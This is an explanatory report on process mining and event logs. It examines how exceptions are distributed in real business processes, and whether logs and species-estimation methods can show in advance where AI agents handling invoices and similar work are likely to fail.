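# Where AI agents fail in business processes, and whether event logs can locate the failures

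## What are event logs, exceptions and business agents?

A business process is a set of activities that an organisation repeats to reach some result, such as paying a supplier, settling an insurance claim or answering a support ticket. Most of the software used for this work records each step and when it happened. Process mining is the analysis of those records. Research on it began in the late 1990s. *Process Mining Handbook* (van der Aalst and Carmona, 2022) reports over 40 commercial tools and thousands of organisations that use them.

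Companies now also hand steps of these processes to AI agents, systems that use a language model to choose steps and carry them out through other software. A common view is that agents handle routine work but fail on unusual cases, and that a company can find those cases beforehand by mining its records. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what "unusual" means, so it helps to start with one small process and define the terms precisely.

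### One process and its log

The process is the payment of supplier invoices. A company receives an invoice (R), matches it to the purchase order (M), approves it (A) and pays it (P). If the price on the invoice differs from the price on the order, the company sends the supplier a query (Q) and then matches again. Here are five rows from its records (invented, like all the figures for this company):

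| Case | Activity | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | Receive invoice (R) | 2 March, 09:02 |
| 101 | Match to order (M) | 2 March, 09:10 |
| 102 | Receive invoice (R) | 2 March, 09:14 |
| 101 | Approve (A) | 2 March, 11:30 |
| 101 | Pay (P) | 6 March, 08:00 |

An event log is a table with one row per event. *Business Process Variant Analysis* (Taymouri, La Rosa and colleagues, 2019) treats the case number, the activity and the time as mandatory columns. Real logs usually have more columns, such as the person who did the step or the amount of money.

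A *case* is one run of the process, here the handling of one invoice. The *trace* of a case is its activities in time order. Invoice 101 has the trace ⟨R, M, A, P⟩, and invoice 102 has only ⟨R⟩ so far. If 102 turns out to have the wrong price, its finished trace will be ⟨R, M, Q, M, A, P⟩.

A *variant* is a distinct sequence of activities, and all cases with the same sequence belong to the same variant. (Taymouri and colleagues use the word differently, for any group of cases that share an attribute such as the country.) For many purposes an analyst can throw away everything except the number of cases in each variant. A month of 1,000 invoices then shrinks to one line, with the counts as superscripts:

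[⟨R, M, A, P⟩⁸⁵⁰, ⟨R, M, Q, M, A, P⟩¹⁰⁹, ⟨R, M, P⟩⁴⁰, ⟨R, M, Q, M, Q, M, A, P⟩¹]

That is a drastic compression. The amounts, the suppliers and the wording of the invoices have all gone.

A *process model* is a formal description of the sequences of activities that a process allows. This company's model allows R, then M, then the pair Q, M any number of times, then A and P:

⟨R, M, (Q, M)ᵏ, A, P⟩, for k = 0, 1, 2, …

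Three of the four variants in the month's log fit this model. The fourth, ⟨R, M, P⟩, does not, because the company paid without approving. A difference like this between a trace and the model is called a *deviation*, and searching for deviations is called conformance checking. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025) describes it as comparing recorded traces with a prescribed model or set of rules.

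*BPI Challenge 2019* is a public log of the same sort of work at some of the 60 subsidiaries of a multinational paint and coatings company. It has 251,734 cases and 1,595,923 events, covering 42 activities, 607 human users and 20 automated "batch" users. Matching there is more elaborate than a single M. Some purchases need a two-way match, in which the invoice's value must agree with the order, and others need a three-way match, in which the record of the delivered goods must also agree.

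A case in that log is a line of a purchase order, and one line can involve many invoices. A year's rent, for example, is one line with twelve invoices. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as a case before counting variants, and a different choice gives different variants. The choice can also distort the numbers. If each invoice is a case, a payment run that settles three invoices at once becomes three payment rows. Van der Aalst and Carmona warn that this kind of duplication can mislead managers.

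### Exceptions

An exception is a case that the standard procedure does not settle and that needs special handling. Strong and Miller (1995), in *Exceptions and Exception Handling in Computerized Information Processes*, argue that exceptions are not rare. They define exceptions as cases that a computer system cannot process correctly without manual intervention, including errors, requests to depart from the standard procedure, and situations that nobody designed the system for. At the large organisation they studied, order processors routinely corrected the computer's choice of plant before an order went out. Other research they cite found exceptions so frequent that staff had developed a routine for them.

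The price mismatch is an exception of this everyday kind, affecting 110 of the 1,000 invoices. It has its own step in the process and the model allows it, so it isn't a deviation.

Under the 1995 definition, what counts as an exception depends on the software. A language model can read a supplier's rambling email about a price change, which would stop a fixed program. Replacing a fixed program with a language model may well change which cases need a person, possibly adding some as well as removing others.

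### What an agent does with an invoice

*Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as something that repeatedly senses its environment, reasons about which action fits its goals, and acts. This definition includes human clerks, but this report concerns agents that run on language models. An agent acts through *tools*, such as a database query or a messaging service. The paper distinguishes agents from automation, which carries out a predefined workflow exactly as specified. For example, a batch job that pays every approved invoice at eight in the morning is automation, whereas an agent that finds a price mismatch can choose to look for a later price agreement, write to the supplier, or hand the case to a clerk.

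*Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists agents that do a range of tasks. For example, one reads the invoice document, and another does the two-way or three-way match, accounting for tolerances, earlier invoices and customer-specific rules. Another follows up on missing goods receipts.

*TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) works through an invented example in which a clerk asks an agent to validate a $45,000 invoice from a consulting firm. The agent reads the company's written procedure, looks up the vendor, compares the invoice with the purchase order, finds the contract, and confirms that the remaining budget of $127,500 covers the invoice. It then tells the clerk that all the checks have passed and that the accounts payable manager should approve the invoice.

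In an event log like the one above, all of that might be one row, M. The detail is in a different record, the *agent trace*, which holds the agent's model calls, tool calls and messages during one task. Vu, Körner and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Mining*, built a simulated coffee shop run by four agents and published a fragment of such a trace. When a customer orders an espresso for Max, the trace shows four records within 0.7 seconds: the customer's message, the start of the order agent, a call to the language model (372 tokens of text in, 27 out), and a call to a tool that processes the order.

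The two kinds of record do not match automatically. Vu and colleagues propose a format in which a case is a whole conversation, but the company's case is an invoice, which can take several conversations. Process mining also needs activity names that recur from case to case. According to Vu and colleagues, the usual tools for monitoring agents do not supply these names, so someone must first sort the low-level steps into standard types. The event log, for its part, has no place to record what the agent read and then ignored.

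### Rare, deviating, hard, costly

People say "edge case" for at least four different things. A case is *rare* if few cases share its variant. It *deviates* if its trace differs from the process model. It is *hard* if a particular agent tends to get it wrong, and *costly* if getting it wrong does serious damage. Four invoices pull these apart:

| Invoice | Trace | Rare | Deviates | Hard | Costly |
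|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small order, price wrong twice | ⟨R, M, Q, M, Q, M, A, P⟩ | yes | no | no | no |
| Monthly office rent | ⟨R, M, P⟩ | no | yes | no | no |
| Consulting work, after a change of policy | ⟨R, M, A, P⟩ | no | no | yes | somewhat |
| Machine for $600,000, everything in order | ⟨R, M, A, P⟩ | no | no | no | yes |

The invoice with two wrong prices is the only one of its variant that month, but it is easy to handle, since an agent that can send one query and match the invoice again can presumably do so twice.

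The rent invoices deviate from the process model forty times a month because a standing agreement covers them, so nobody approves each one, and whoever drew the model forgot about them. Frequency doesn't settle whether such a deviation is harmless. *On the Potential of Large Language Models to Solve Semantics-Aware Process Mining* (Rebmann, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an invoice created for a rejected purchase order, which is wrong however often it happens. The same event label can also mean routine progress in one organisation and a compliance violation in another (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *From Event Logs to Governed Action*).

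What a deviation means also depends on where the model comes from. Van der Aalst and Carmona distinguish models that people write to prescribe the process from models that software derives from the log to capture its dominant behaviour. Behaviour that deviates from a prescriptive model is undesired, whereas behaviour that deviates from a derived model is only rare. A model derived from this company's log might well include the rent payments and leave out the second supplier query, which would swap the two verdicts in the table.

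The consulting invoice is the one from Zhao and colleagues, and the agent got it wrong. The written procedure dated from January and required a review by the procurement department only above $50,000. In October the company had lowered the limit for professional services to $25,000, and nobody had updated the procedure. Every tool call succeeded. The vendor record even contained a field saying that procurement review was required, but the procedure did not mention that field and the agent passed over it. An internal audit found the mistake after the payment. In the event log, this invoice would look like the 850 most ordinary ones. (A model with a procurement step would expose the omission, if the company had remembered to update the model.)

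That story is an illustration and doesn't show how often such things happen. Tests offer some support for the idea that ordinary work can be hard for agents. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave a three-way matching task to 15 configurations of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Ten completed it when they had the final information from the start. Six of those ten failed when a correction to the goods receipt, which is not an unusual event, arrived partway through. The exact numbers are weak evidence because these were small models, run only once per condition on Apple computers or 24 GB graphics cards.

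*Context2Agent Bench* (2026) reports similar results for customer support. In most failed checks, the agent already had the rule it needed. When a request was vague, agents guessed field values or closed the ticket early instead of asking for clarification.

Unlike rarity and deviation, hardness depends on the agent. Five of the 15 configurations failed the matching task even without a correction. A log recorded before an agent was introduced cannot contain that agent's mistakes, and at best contains features that correlate with them.

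The $600,000 machine is easy, common and correct, but a mistake with it would still be expensive. The cost also depends on the kind of mistake. When an agent flags a valid invoice, a clerk mostly just loses some time. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build agents for jobs such as invoice screening, treats missing a faulty invoice as the costly error, and 30% of the score in that task depends on the share of faulty invoices that the agent flags.

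### The claim under test

The common view combines two separate claims, that agents fail mainly on rare cases and that people can identify those cases in advance from event logs.

The claim about failures has a precedent. Van der Aalst and Carmona write that a small share of variants typically covers most cases, and that the remaining cases often account for the majority of performance and compliance problems. They are describing delays and rule breaches in business processes generally, so extending their observation to the mistakes of language models requires separate evidence.

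"Mainly" is also ambiguous. It could mean that agents fail at a higher *rate* on rare cases, or that rare cases make up *most of the failures*, and the second is much more demanding. Let *t* be the share of cases that are rare, *f* the failure rate on rare cases and *g* the failure rate on common ones. Rare cases produce most of the failures only if

*t* · *f* > (1 − *t*) · *g*, or equivalently *f* / *g* > (1 − *t*) / *t*.

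If a fifth of the cases are rare, the agent's failure rate on them must be more than four times its rate on the rest for them to account for most of its mistakes. For example, if an agent processes 1,000 invoices, 200 of them rare, and fails on 9% of the rare ones and 3% of the common ones, it makes 18 mistakes on rare invoices and 24 on common ones. Sending every rare invoice to a person would remove fewer than half of the agent's mistakes.

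*Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (2026) argues that process mining has laid the foundations for agents to sense the state of a process and act on it. Yang and colleagues also want to build on logs, but they call them partial and want a system to refuse to act when the log cannot justify the action. A log can reveal failures in advance only if cases of the relevant kind have already occurred and the recorded columns distinguish them from cases the agent will handle well. An analyst who sorted this company's log by frequency would immediately find the invoice with two wrong prices, but would have no reason to examine the consulting invoice.

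## How are exceptions distributed in real workflows?

Sorting a log by frequency, as that analyst did, turns up a short tail in some processes and almost nothing but tail in others. Augusto, Conforti and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Discovery of Process Models from Event Logs*, compared seven methods of deriving process models, using 24 real logs, twelve of them public and twelve from companies. They give the number of distinct traces (that is, of variants) in each log as a percentage of its cases. For 150,370 road traffic fines in Italy the figure is 0.2%. For 13,087 loan applications at a Dutch bank it is 33.4%, and for 1,050 hospital cases of sepsis it is 80.6%. The company logs range from 0.01% to 99.9%. (The bottom of that range can't be exact. One of the logs listed at 0.01% has only 739 cases, which would give it less than a tenth of a variant.)

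The sepsis percentage is the number of variants divided by the number of cases, so it doesn't mean that four out of five patients were exceptions. The invoice company has four variants in 1,000 cases, or 0.4%, although 11% of its invoices had a wrong price and it paid another 4% without approval.

The number of variants as a percentage of cases also tends to fall as a log gets longer, because common variants keep recurring. *An empirical investigation of different classifiers, encoding and ensemble schemes* (Tama, Comuzzi and Ko, 2020) used a sample of 10,000 road fines with 44 variants, or 0.44%. The full log has 231 variants, or 0.15%, according to *Navigating Process Mining* (2024). The percentage also doesn't reflect how different the variants are. *The Connection between Process Complexity of Event Sequences and Models* (Augusto, Mendling and colleagues, 2021) points out that two logs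 can have the same number of variants even if the variants are nearly identical in one log but not in the other.

The most common variant in the road fines log is one that many people would call an exception. It covers 56,482 fines, or 38%, and its five steps end in credit collection, presumably because the driver didn't pay.

### Studies that remove the tail

Some of the published percentages describe logs from which researchers had already removed some infrequent behaviour. Augusto and colleagues filtered the logs of the 2014, 2015 and 2017 BPI Challenges, a yearly competition in which analysts work on a real log. They did so because models derived from the full logs scored close to zero, or had no computable score, on a measure that combines how much of the log a model can reproduce with how little other behaviour it allows.

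*Quantifying the Re-identification Risk of Event Logs for Process Mining* (Nuñez von Voigt, Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues, 2020) lists the sizes of the full logs, which show how much went missing. The 2017 log, also from loan applications, shrank from 31,509 cases to 21,861, a loss of 31%. The 2014 log lost 11% of its cases. In one of the 2015 building-permit logs, the number of activity names fell from 398 to 70.

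*A Novel Approach to Process Discovery with Enhanced Loop Handling* (2024) treats the 2012 loan log in the same way. The full log has 13,087 cases and 4,366 variants, and the filtered log has 9,333 cases and 612 variants. Before the analysis began, the filter removed 3,754 cases (29%) and the same number of variants (86%), so each removed variant had occurred only once.

Filtering out rare behavior is reasonable for someone who wants a readable diagram, but nobody can study the tail in a filtered log. The percentages that Augusto and colleagues give for seven of their twelve public logs describe only what was left after filtering. If a company derives its process model from a filtered log and then checks new cases against it, many of the rare but harmless ones will probably show up as deviations.

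### The 80/20 claim

A common rule of thumb holds that about 20% of the variants cover about 80% of the cases. Fasolino (2026), in *Process Mining of Patient Flow in an Emergency Department*, puts the expectation for a well-structured process at 10 to 20% of the variants, and then finds that a hospital's emergency department comes nowhere near it. Tama and colleagues counted the variants needed to reach 80% in six public logs. Here are all seven logs:

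| Log | Cases | Variants | Variants needed for 80% of cases | As a share of all variants | Variants that occur once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital billing | 10,000 | 288 | 3 | 1% | at most 285 |
| Help desk | 3,804 | 154 | 5 | 3% | at most 149 |
| Road fines (sample) | 10,000 | 44 | 2 | 5% | at most 42 |
| IT incidents, 2013 | 7,554 | 2,278 | 767 | 34% | at least 1,511 |
| Loans, 2012 | 13,087 | 4,366 | 1,748 | 40% | at least 3,754 |
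| Emergency department | 1,754 | 884 | at least 533 | 60% | at least 367 |
| Sepsis | 1,050 | 846 | 635 | 75% | at least 642 |

The last column is calculated from the published counts. In the sepsis log, for example, giving each of the 846 variants one case leaves 204 cases, so at most 204 variants can occur more than once and at least 642 occur only once. The emergency department figure needed a correction. Fasolino reports that 519 variants cover 80% of cases, but that would leave 351 cases for the other 365 variants, and each variant needs at least one.

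None of the seven logs is close to 80/20. The billing, help desk and road fine logs are far more concentrated, with two to five variants covering four fifths of the work. The other four are far less concentrated. The loan log is one of these four, even though the bank declined 3,429 applications, about a quarter, as soon as they came in.

The purchase orders in the 2019 BPI Challenge are distributed more like the road fines. In *Efficient and Compliant Purchase Order Handling*, Gutermuth, Lahann and colleagues count 11,973 variants across 251,734 cases, and a single variant covers 79,487 of those cases, or 32%. That variant is the expected sequence: create the order line, receive an invoice from the vendor, record the goods, record the invoice, and clear it.

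These counts bear directly on the claim that agents fail mainly on rare cases, because the fewer rare cases there are, the higher the agent's failure rate on them must be if they are to account for most of its failures. Suppose that "rare" means that the variant occurs once. Then:

- Among the 150,370 road fines, at most 230 are rare. If an agent failed on every one of those and on a mere 0.2% of the others, it would still make more mistakes on the others (about 300).
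- Among the purchase orders, its failure rate on rare cases would have to be at least 20 times as high.
- Among the 2012 loans, about 2.5 times as high would be enough.
- In the sepsis log, rare cases are at least 61% of the total, so they would account for most failures even if the agent handled them exactly as well as the rest.

The claim doesn't hold for the road fines even under a looser definition of "rare". If "rare" covers every variant with fewer than ten cases, at most 2,070 fines qualify, and the agent would have to fail on them about 70 times as often as on the others for the claim to be true. The claim is true for the sepsis log, but it gives no information about agents there. A company that wants to test the claim on its own process should first find out which of these logs its own log resembles.

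Only tests of agents can show whether they do fail 2.5 times as often on rare cases. Some evidence suggests that simpler statistical models, which predict the next step of a case, do worse when cases are rare. Tama and colleagues found that the best of these models were right about 85% of the time on the three concentrated logs and about 65% on the spread-out ones. *Evaluating Predictive Business Process Monitoring Approaches on Small Event Logs* (Käppel, Jablonski and Schönig, 2021) reports that such models predict frequent variants very well but hardly ever predict rare ones, because they treat the rare ones as standard cases. Agents may not follow the same pattern, because these models learn only from the log, while a language model can use a great deal of other knowledge when it processes an invoice.

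### How variants multiply

In a process with 4,366 variants, much of that number comes from how software logs the work. A small number of exceptions can produce many variants in several ways.

Loops can produce many variants from a few activities. The emergency department's log has only six activity names but 884 variants. Three of its ten most common variants differ only in whether the staff checked the patient's vital signs once, twice or three times. The same happens with purchases of services. Gutermuth and colleagues found that the company recorded a service entry and a goods receipt for each delivery, so two otherwise identical contracts fall into different variants if one had eleven deliveries and the other twelve. These purchases belong to a category that has 6% of the cases in the company's log but 35% of the variants (4,228 of 11,973).

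One remedy is to cut every repeated sequence down to two copies, so that traces with three, four and five rounds become the same. *Efficient Conformance Checking using Approximate Alignment Computation with Tandem Repeats* (2020) does this to speed up the comparison of logs with models. But it discards the number of repetitions, which sometimes matters. A tenth query to the same supplier probably means there is a dispute. In the emergency department, the average wait between two successive checks was 93 minutes. This could mean too few nurses or patients waiting for a bed, and Fasolino could not tell which from the log.

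If several steps can happen in any order, each order counts as a separate variant, so *n* such steps can produce *n*! variants. *Process Mining-Driven Optimization of a Consumer Loan Approvals Process*, by Bautista, Wangikar and Akbar, describes an example from the 2012 loan log. When the bank granted a loan, its system recorded four events (offer accepted, application approved, registered, activated) at almost the same time and in random order. The differences between their 24 possible orders are meaningless. Dropping these and other redundant events reduced the number of variants from 4,366 to 3,346. The paper uses only twelve categories to describe how and at what stage applications ended, excluding 399 that were still open.

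The more kinds of event a log distinguishes, the less often two traces match. *Towards Quantifying Privacy in Process Mining* (2020) uses the 2017 loan log but keeps only the events about the state of the application, which have ten names. All 31,509 cases then fall into 102 variants. The version that Augusto and colleagues used has 41 names and nearly 8,800 variants, even after their filter had removed almost a third of the cases. *Guiding the generation of counterfactual explanations through temporal background knowledge* (2024) uses a set of 753 building-permit cases with 396 activity names. It has 752 variants, so only two permits went through the same sequence of steps.

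An analyst can also count two cases as different when the same steps involved different people, amounts or suppliers. Käppel and colleagues define variants relative to whichever attributes the analyst picks, and give an example with a log of three cases. Two of the cases are the same by activity alone, but all three differ once the employee who did each step is included. To study how easily an outsider could identify people in published logs, Nuñez von Voigt and colleagues looked at 43,809 applications for farm subsidies. The payment alone singled out 41% of the applications, and the full set of case attributes singled out 84.5%.

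This last mechanism makes risky cases hard to find, because a case's risk often depends on its attributes. The invoice for the $600,000 machine differs from similar invoices only in the amount. But if an analyst adds the amount, the supplier and the clerk to the definition, nearly every invoice becomes unique, so rarity no longer helps identify the risky ones.

Grouping cases by what they have in common works better than counting variants. In *Process Mining Applied to the BPI Challenge 2012*, Bose and van der Aalst split the loan log by final decision, offer and suspicion of fraud, and concluded that the process is "in fact rather simple". They also found cases that do look like exceptions, such as loans approved by an automated user and work that continued on applications after the bank had approved or cancelled them. Counting variants would not have distinguished these cases from thousands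 of harmless reorderings.

In the emergency department, it is unclear what would count as an exception. Nearly every patient is unusual when judged by frequency, but when Fasolino derived a model from the log and replayed all 1,754 cases on it, none deviated. That is partly because the model is permissive, and Fasolino takes it as a sign that the department has no standard pathway.

### Exceptions as clerks meet them

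To the people who do the work, an exception is any case that the system can't finish without help, even if such cases are common. The order processors Strong and Miller studied met them all the time. If the software logs only an order's creation and release, a corrected order has the same trace as one that needed no correction.

The purchase-order log allows a rough comparison for invoicing. For most order lines, the company allows the invoice to arrive before the goods, and more than 90% of these lines had one invoice and one delivery. The rest had several invoices or deliveries, which makes matching harder. When a line had several of both, Gutermuth and colleagues could not tell which invoice belonged to which delivery and used averages instead. For another 15,182 lines, the company requires the goods to arrive first. In these lines they found 1,704 sequences in which the invoice came before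 the goods, a possible breach of the rule. One line can contain several such sequences, so at most about 11% of these lines are affected.

Neither figure is an exception rate in the clerk's sense, since an order with twelve planned deliveries may need no special handling and an early invoice may have a good explanation. Still, both suggest that about one invoicing case in ten has complications, so an agent that took over this work would meet them every day. That rate fits Strong and Miller's view that exceptions are part of normal work much better than the view that they are rare outliers.

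Approval problems don't appear in the log because the company removed the approval procedures for orders and for the settlement of invoices before publishing it. If the invented invoice company did the same, its forty unapproved rent payments and 850 ordinary invoices would all be recorded as ⟨R, M, P⟩, making the only deviation in its log indistinguishable from the most common variant.

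## Which exceptions are missing from an event log?

The company cut the approvals from the public version of its purchase-order log, so anyone who analyses that version will miss real work. Other exceptions are missing because they haven't happened yet. Collecting more cases will eventually reveal those exceptions, but it won't recover the approvals.

*Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of missing data. A log can lack whole traces, a trace can lack some of its events, and an event can lack details such as who carried it out. Statistical methods can help with missing traces under certain assumptions, but they help much less with missing events and details.

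### Exceptions that haven't happened yet

An event log is only a sample of what a process can produce, and an analyst may keep only part of the log to save computing time. *All that glitters is not gold* (Van der Werf, Polyvyanyy and colleagues, 2022) gives a toy example with eight cases in four variants. Taking a quarter of the cases in each variant, and rounding, leaves one case of the most common variant and none of the other three.

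Ecologists face a similar problem when a survey of a forest misses some species, and they use formulas to estimate how many it missed. Kabierski, Richter and Weidlich (2024), in *Addressing the Log Representativeness Problem using Species Discovery*, show how to apply these formulas to event logs by treating each case as an individual animal and each variant as a species.

Take a larger invoice company than the earlier one, with a log of 10,000 invoices from one year (the figures are again invented). The log has 600 variants, of which 400 occur once and 80 occur twice. The other 120 variants account for the remaining 9,440 invoices. Write *S* for the number of variants in the log, *f*₁ for the number that occur once and *f*₂ for the number that occur twice. The Chao1 estimate, which comes from the statistician Anne Chao, is

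total variants ≈ *S* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂) = 600 + 400² / 160 = 1,600.

So about 1,000 variants are missing, and the log contains 600 / 1,600 = 37.5% of the total. This percentage is the log's *completeness*.

The reasoning behind the formula is short. Suppose that all the rare variants are equally likely, that there are *N* of them, and that a log of this size contains each one λ times on average. By the Poisson distribution, about *N*e^(−λ) of them never occur in the log, *N*λe^(−λ) occur once and *N*λ²e^(−λ)/2 occur twice. Square the number that occur once, divide by twice the number that occur twice, and what remains is *N*e^(−λ), the number that never occur. (In the example, λ is 0.4.)

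In reality some rare variants are rarer than others, so the true number of missing variants is higher than 1,600. *An Algebraic Derivation of Chao's Estimator of the Number of Species* stresses that such an estimate is a minimum. According to *Constructing a lower-bound estimate of the global number of insect species*, even the most powerful methods can't give an accurate total while many rare species remain undetected, but they can give an accurate lower bound.

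The other estimate is *coverage*, the probability that the next case belongs to a variant already in the log. Chao, Kubota and colleagues, in *Quantifying sample completeness and comparing diversities among assemblages*, trace it to Alan Turing's wartime work on intercepted German code. With *n* for the number of cases, the simple version is

coverage ≈ 1 − *f*₁ / *n* = 1 − 400 / 10,000 = 96%.

This works because the next invoice to arrive is about as likely to have a new variant as an invoice picked at random from the log is to have a variant that appears nowhere else in the log. Of the 10,000 invoices in the log, 400 have such a variant, so the next invoice has about a 4% chance of having a new one.

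The log is thus missing most of the variants but very few of the invoices. The two figures differ because completeness counts every variant equally, whereas coverage weights each variant by how often it occurs. The 1,000 missing variants together account for 4% of the invoices, so each one occurs on average once in 25,000 invoices.

Coverage is the more useful measure for an agent because it describes the invoices that will arrive. About 400 of the next 10,000 will follow a sequence that isn't in the log. Completeness matters more to someone listing exceptions before launch, because a list of every variant in the log would still leave out about 1,000 others.

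Coverage also limits how many of an agent's failures can come from new variants, by the same arithmetic as for rare cases. If 4% of invoices are new variants and the agent fails on 3% of the familiar ones, the new ones account for most of its failures only if it fails on more than 72% of them. A few of the failures on new variants could still be very expensive, though, and coverage does not measure cost.

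Coverage is easy to calculate for the real logs because it requires only the number of variants that occur once. It is at least 99.8% for the road fines and at least 95% for the purchase orders, but at most 71% for the 2012 loans and at most 39% for the sepsis cases. The hospital should therefore expect at least six of its next ten sepsis patients to follow a new sequence. A new sequence isn't necessarily an exception, as the meaningless reorderings in the loan log show.

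### Loops, and other things to count

Imenkamp, Kabierski and colleagues (2025) point out in *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* that the number of species has to be finite. Variants don't meet this condition if the process has a loop. The small invoice company's model, for example, allows any number of supplier queries, and therefore infinitely many variants.

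The formula can also be badly wrong when there is little data, as in the small company's month. When no variant occurs exactly twice, Imenkamp and colleagues replace the second term with *f*₁(*f*₁ − 1)/2. That month had four variants, one of which occurred once, so the estimated total is 4 + 0 = 4, which implies that the log is complete. But a supplier could get the price wrong three times next month, which would be a variant missing from the log.

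One way to avoid the problem with loops is to count pairs of activities that directly follow each other, such as R then M, instead of variants. The number of possible pairs is finite, and a third query adds no new pair. *SpeciAL4PM* (Kabierski, Imenkamp and colleagues, 2024) presents a free tool that computes completeness and coverage for single activities, pairs, longer runs and whole variants. The tool also estimates how many more cases a company would need to reach a chosen level of completeness.

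A log can be complete for pairs and still lack an exception that an auditor would want to find. Suppose the small company has a price dispute with a supplier and then pays without approval: ⟨R, M, Q, M, P⟩. This has never happened before, and it looks much more worrying than an unapproved rent payment. But all of its pairs are already in the log, since M then P occurs in every rent payment.

### How many cases it takes to see a rare path

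If a process takes some path with probability *p*, then *n* independent cases all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To see the path at least once with 95% confidence, a company needs enough cases to bring this below 0.05:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ < 0.05, or equivalently *n* > log 0.05 / log(1 − *p*).

A log needs about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of including a path that occurs once in 1,000 cases. One example is not much use for testing an agent, but a 95% chance of at least ten examples requires roughly 15,700 cases. Each variant missing from the larger company's log occurs about once in 25,000 invoices, so a 95% chance of seeing it even once requires about 75,000 invoices, or seven and a half years of work.

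Seeing *all* of several rare paths takes more cases than seeing any particular one. Van Hee, Liu and Sidorova (2011), in *Is my event log complete?*, derive a bound for this. If there are *m* paths, each with a probability of at least ε, and α is the acceptable risk of missing any of them, then it is enough to have

*n* ≥ log(α / *m*) / log(1 − ε).

With 50 paths that each occur at least once in 1,000 cases, and a 5% risk, this comes to about 6,900 cases. A company that doesn't know its exceptions will have to guess both *m* and ε.

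By the same arithmetic, if a kind of fraud never appears in 10,000 invoices, its true rate is probably below about 1 in 3,300. That may be reassuring if each instance costs $200, but less so if it costs $2 million.

### How accurate the estimates are

These formulas are hard to test on real logs because nobody knows how many variants the process can produce. *Estimating Global Completeness of Event Logs* (2021) compares several methods on real and artificial logs, and gives this missing ground truth as the main reason the problem has remained unsolved. It calls species estimation itself "still an open problem".

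Ecologists can test their estimators on groups of insects for which they know the true number of species. *Completing Linnaeus's inventory of the Swedish insect fauna* does this for several estimators. The estimators become reasonably robust once the sample contains 50–60% of the species. At 50%, the worst estimates are off by a factor of about 1.9, although the average estimate is considerably better. The larger company's log contains only 37.5% of the estimated total, so its estimate of 1,600 deserves less trust than one made at 50%.

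Recording errors bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Khalighifar, Jiménez and colleagues (2020), in *Inventory statistics meet big data*, found this in simulations and illustrated it with bird records from Cape May, New Jersey. As a dataset becomes very large, even rare species are recorded many times, so one-off sightings are increasingly likely to be mistakes.

A logging error that scrambles a trace has the same effect. If 100 of the larger company's 400 one-off variants are really ordinary invoices with scrambled records, the estimate without them would be 500 + 300²/160, or about 1,060 variants. Errors in 1% of the invoices therefore inflate the estimated total by about half. They lower coverage only from 97% to 96%, which is another reason to prefer coverage. Imenkamp and colleagues also choose coverage over completeness when a log contains errors.

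Their own test on real logs measures whether coverage can help decide how many recent events to use when deriving a process model. On the sepsis log, the resulting models scored 0.76 on average, on the kind of combined measure that led Augusto and colleagues to filter their logs. Models from fixed blocks of 20 events scored 0.61. The comparison slightly favors the coverage method, because 0.76 comes from the best of three ways of counting species. It also gives little information about rare exceptions, because the blocks chosen using coverage averaged fewer than 15 events.

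Correcting for unseen behaviour can also make estimates worse. *Generalization Estimation in Process Mining* tests a related technique, which resamples a log to estimate how well a model describes a process beyond what the log contains. The correction helped when the log was unrepresentative, but sometimes made the estimates worse when the log already represented the process well.

### When the process changes

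These calculations all assume that the probability of each variant is fixed, but Imenkamp and colleagues list four ways in which processes change. A change can be sudden, like the lower limit for procurement review in the consulting example, or recur with the seasons, like extra checks at the end of a financial year. It can also start in one context and gradually spread to the rest, or build up from many small modifications.

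A sudden change can make the coverage estimate badly wrong. Suppose the larger company starts sending all invoices for professional services, which are 8% of its invoices, to the procurement department. Each of them now has an extra step, so none matches a variant in the log. True coverage immediately falls from 96% to about 88%, but the formula still gives 96% because it uses only the old cases.

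Using only recent cases would help, but it leaves fewer of the rare ones. If the company changes its rules every three months, it processes about 2,500 invoices between changes. A path that occurs once in 5,000 invoices has a 61% chance of not appearing in any one of those periods, so the company can't count on seeing it before the rules change again.

A doctoral thesis by Kraus proposes methods for detecting such changes and for recognising when a process is in a steady state, which might help an analyst decide whether an estimate is safe to use. A cruder check is to count how many of the latest month's cases follow a sequence that doesn't appear in earlier months. If the coverage estimate is 96% but 12% of last month's invoices follow a new sequence, the process has probably changed.

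Abb and colleagues (2023), in *A Discussion on Generalization in Next-Activity Prediction*, did something similar with several public logs, for a different purpose. They split each log into training and test data and found that over 80% of the case beginnings in the test data also occurred in the training data. For a help desk log, the figure was close to 100%. They see this as a flaw in how researchers test prediction models, since a model can do well by repeating sequences from its training data. The overlap is only mildly encouraging for coverage, because case beginnings, such as the R that starts every invoice, repeat much more often than whole cases do.

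Introducing an agent changes the process, and the clerks' log cannot be used to estimate the probability of new sequences that the agent may produce.

### Exceptions that left no record

If clerks settle every price dispute by telephone, the event log will contain no disputes, however long it gets. Its coverage may well look excellent, because disputed invoices will have the same traces as ordinary ones.

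A missing event can make an exception look routine or a routine case look like a violation. If a clerk at the small company notices a wrong price, phones the supplier and matches the invoice only after the call, the log shows ⟨R, M, A, P⟩, the same as for a routine case. If a manager approves an ordinary invoice by email and nobody enters the approval, the log shows ⟨R, M, P⟩, as if the approval had been skipped.

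It is hard to say how common this is, because a log can't show how many telephone calls are missing from it. Someone would have to watch the clerks at work or compare the log with mailboxes and telephone records. The limited evidence comes mostly from people who build logs. *Wanna Improve Process Mining Results?* (Bose, Mans and van der Aalst) draws on work in over 100 organisations and reports that real logs tend to be incomplete and noisy. *Graph-based Event Log Repair* (Dissegna, Di Francescomarino and Ronzani, 2025) names manual work and its manual recording as one source of missing information.

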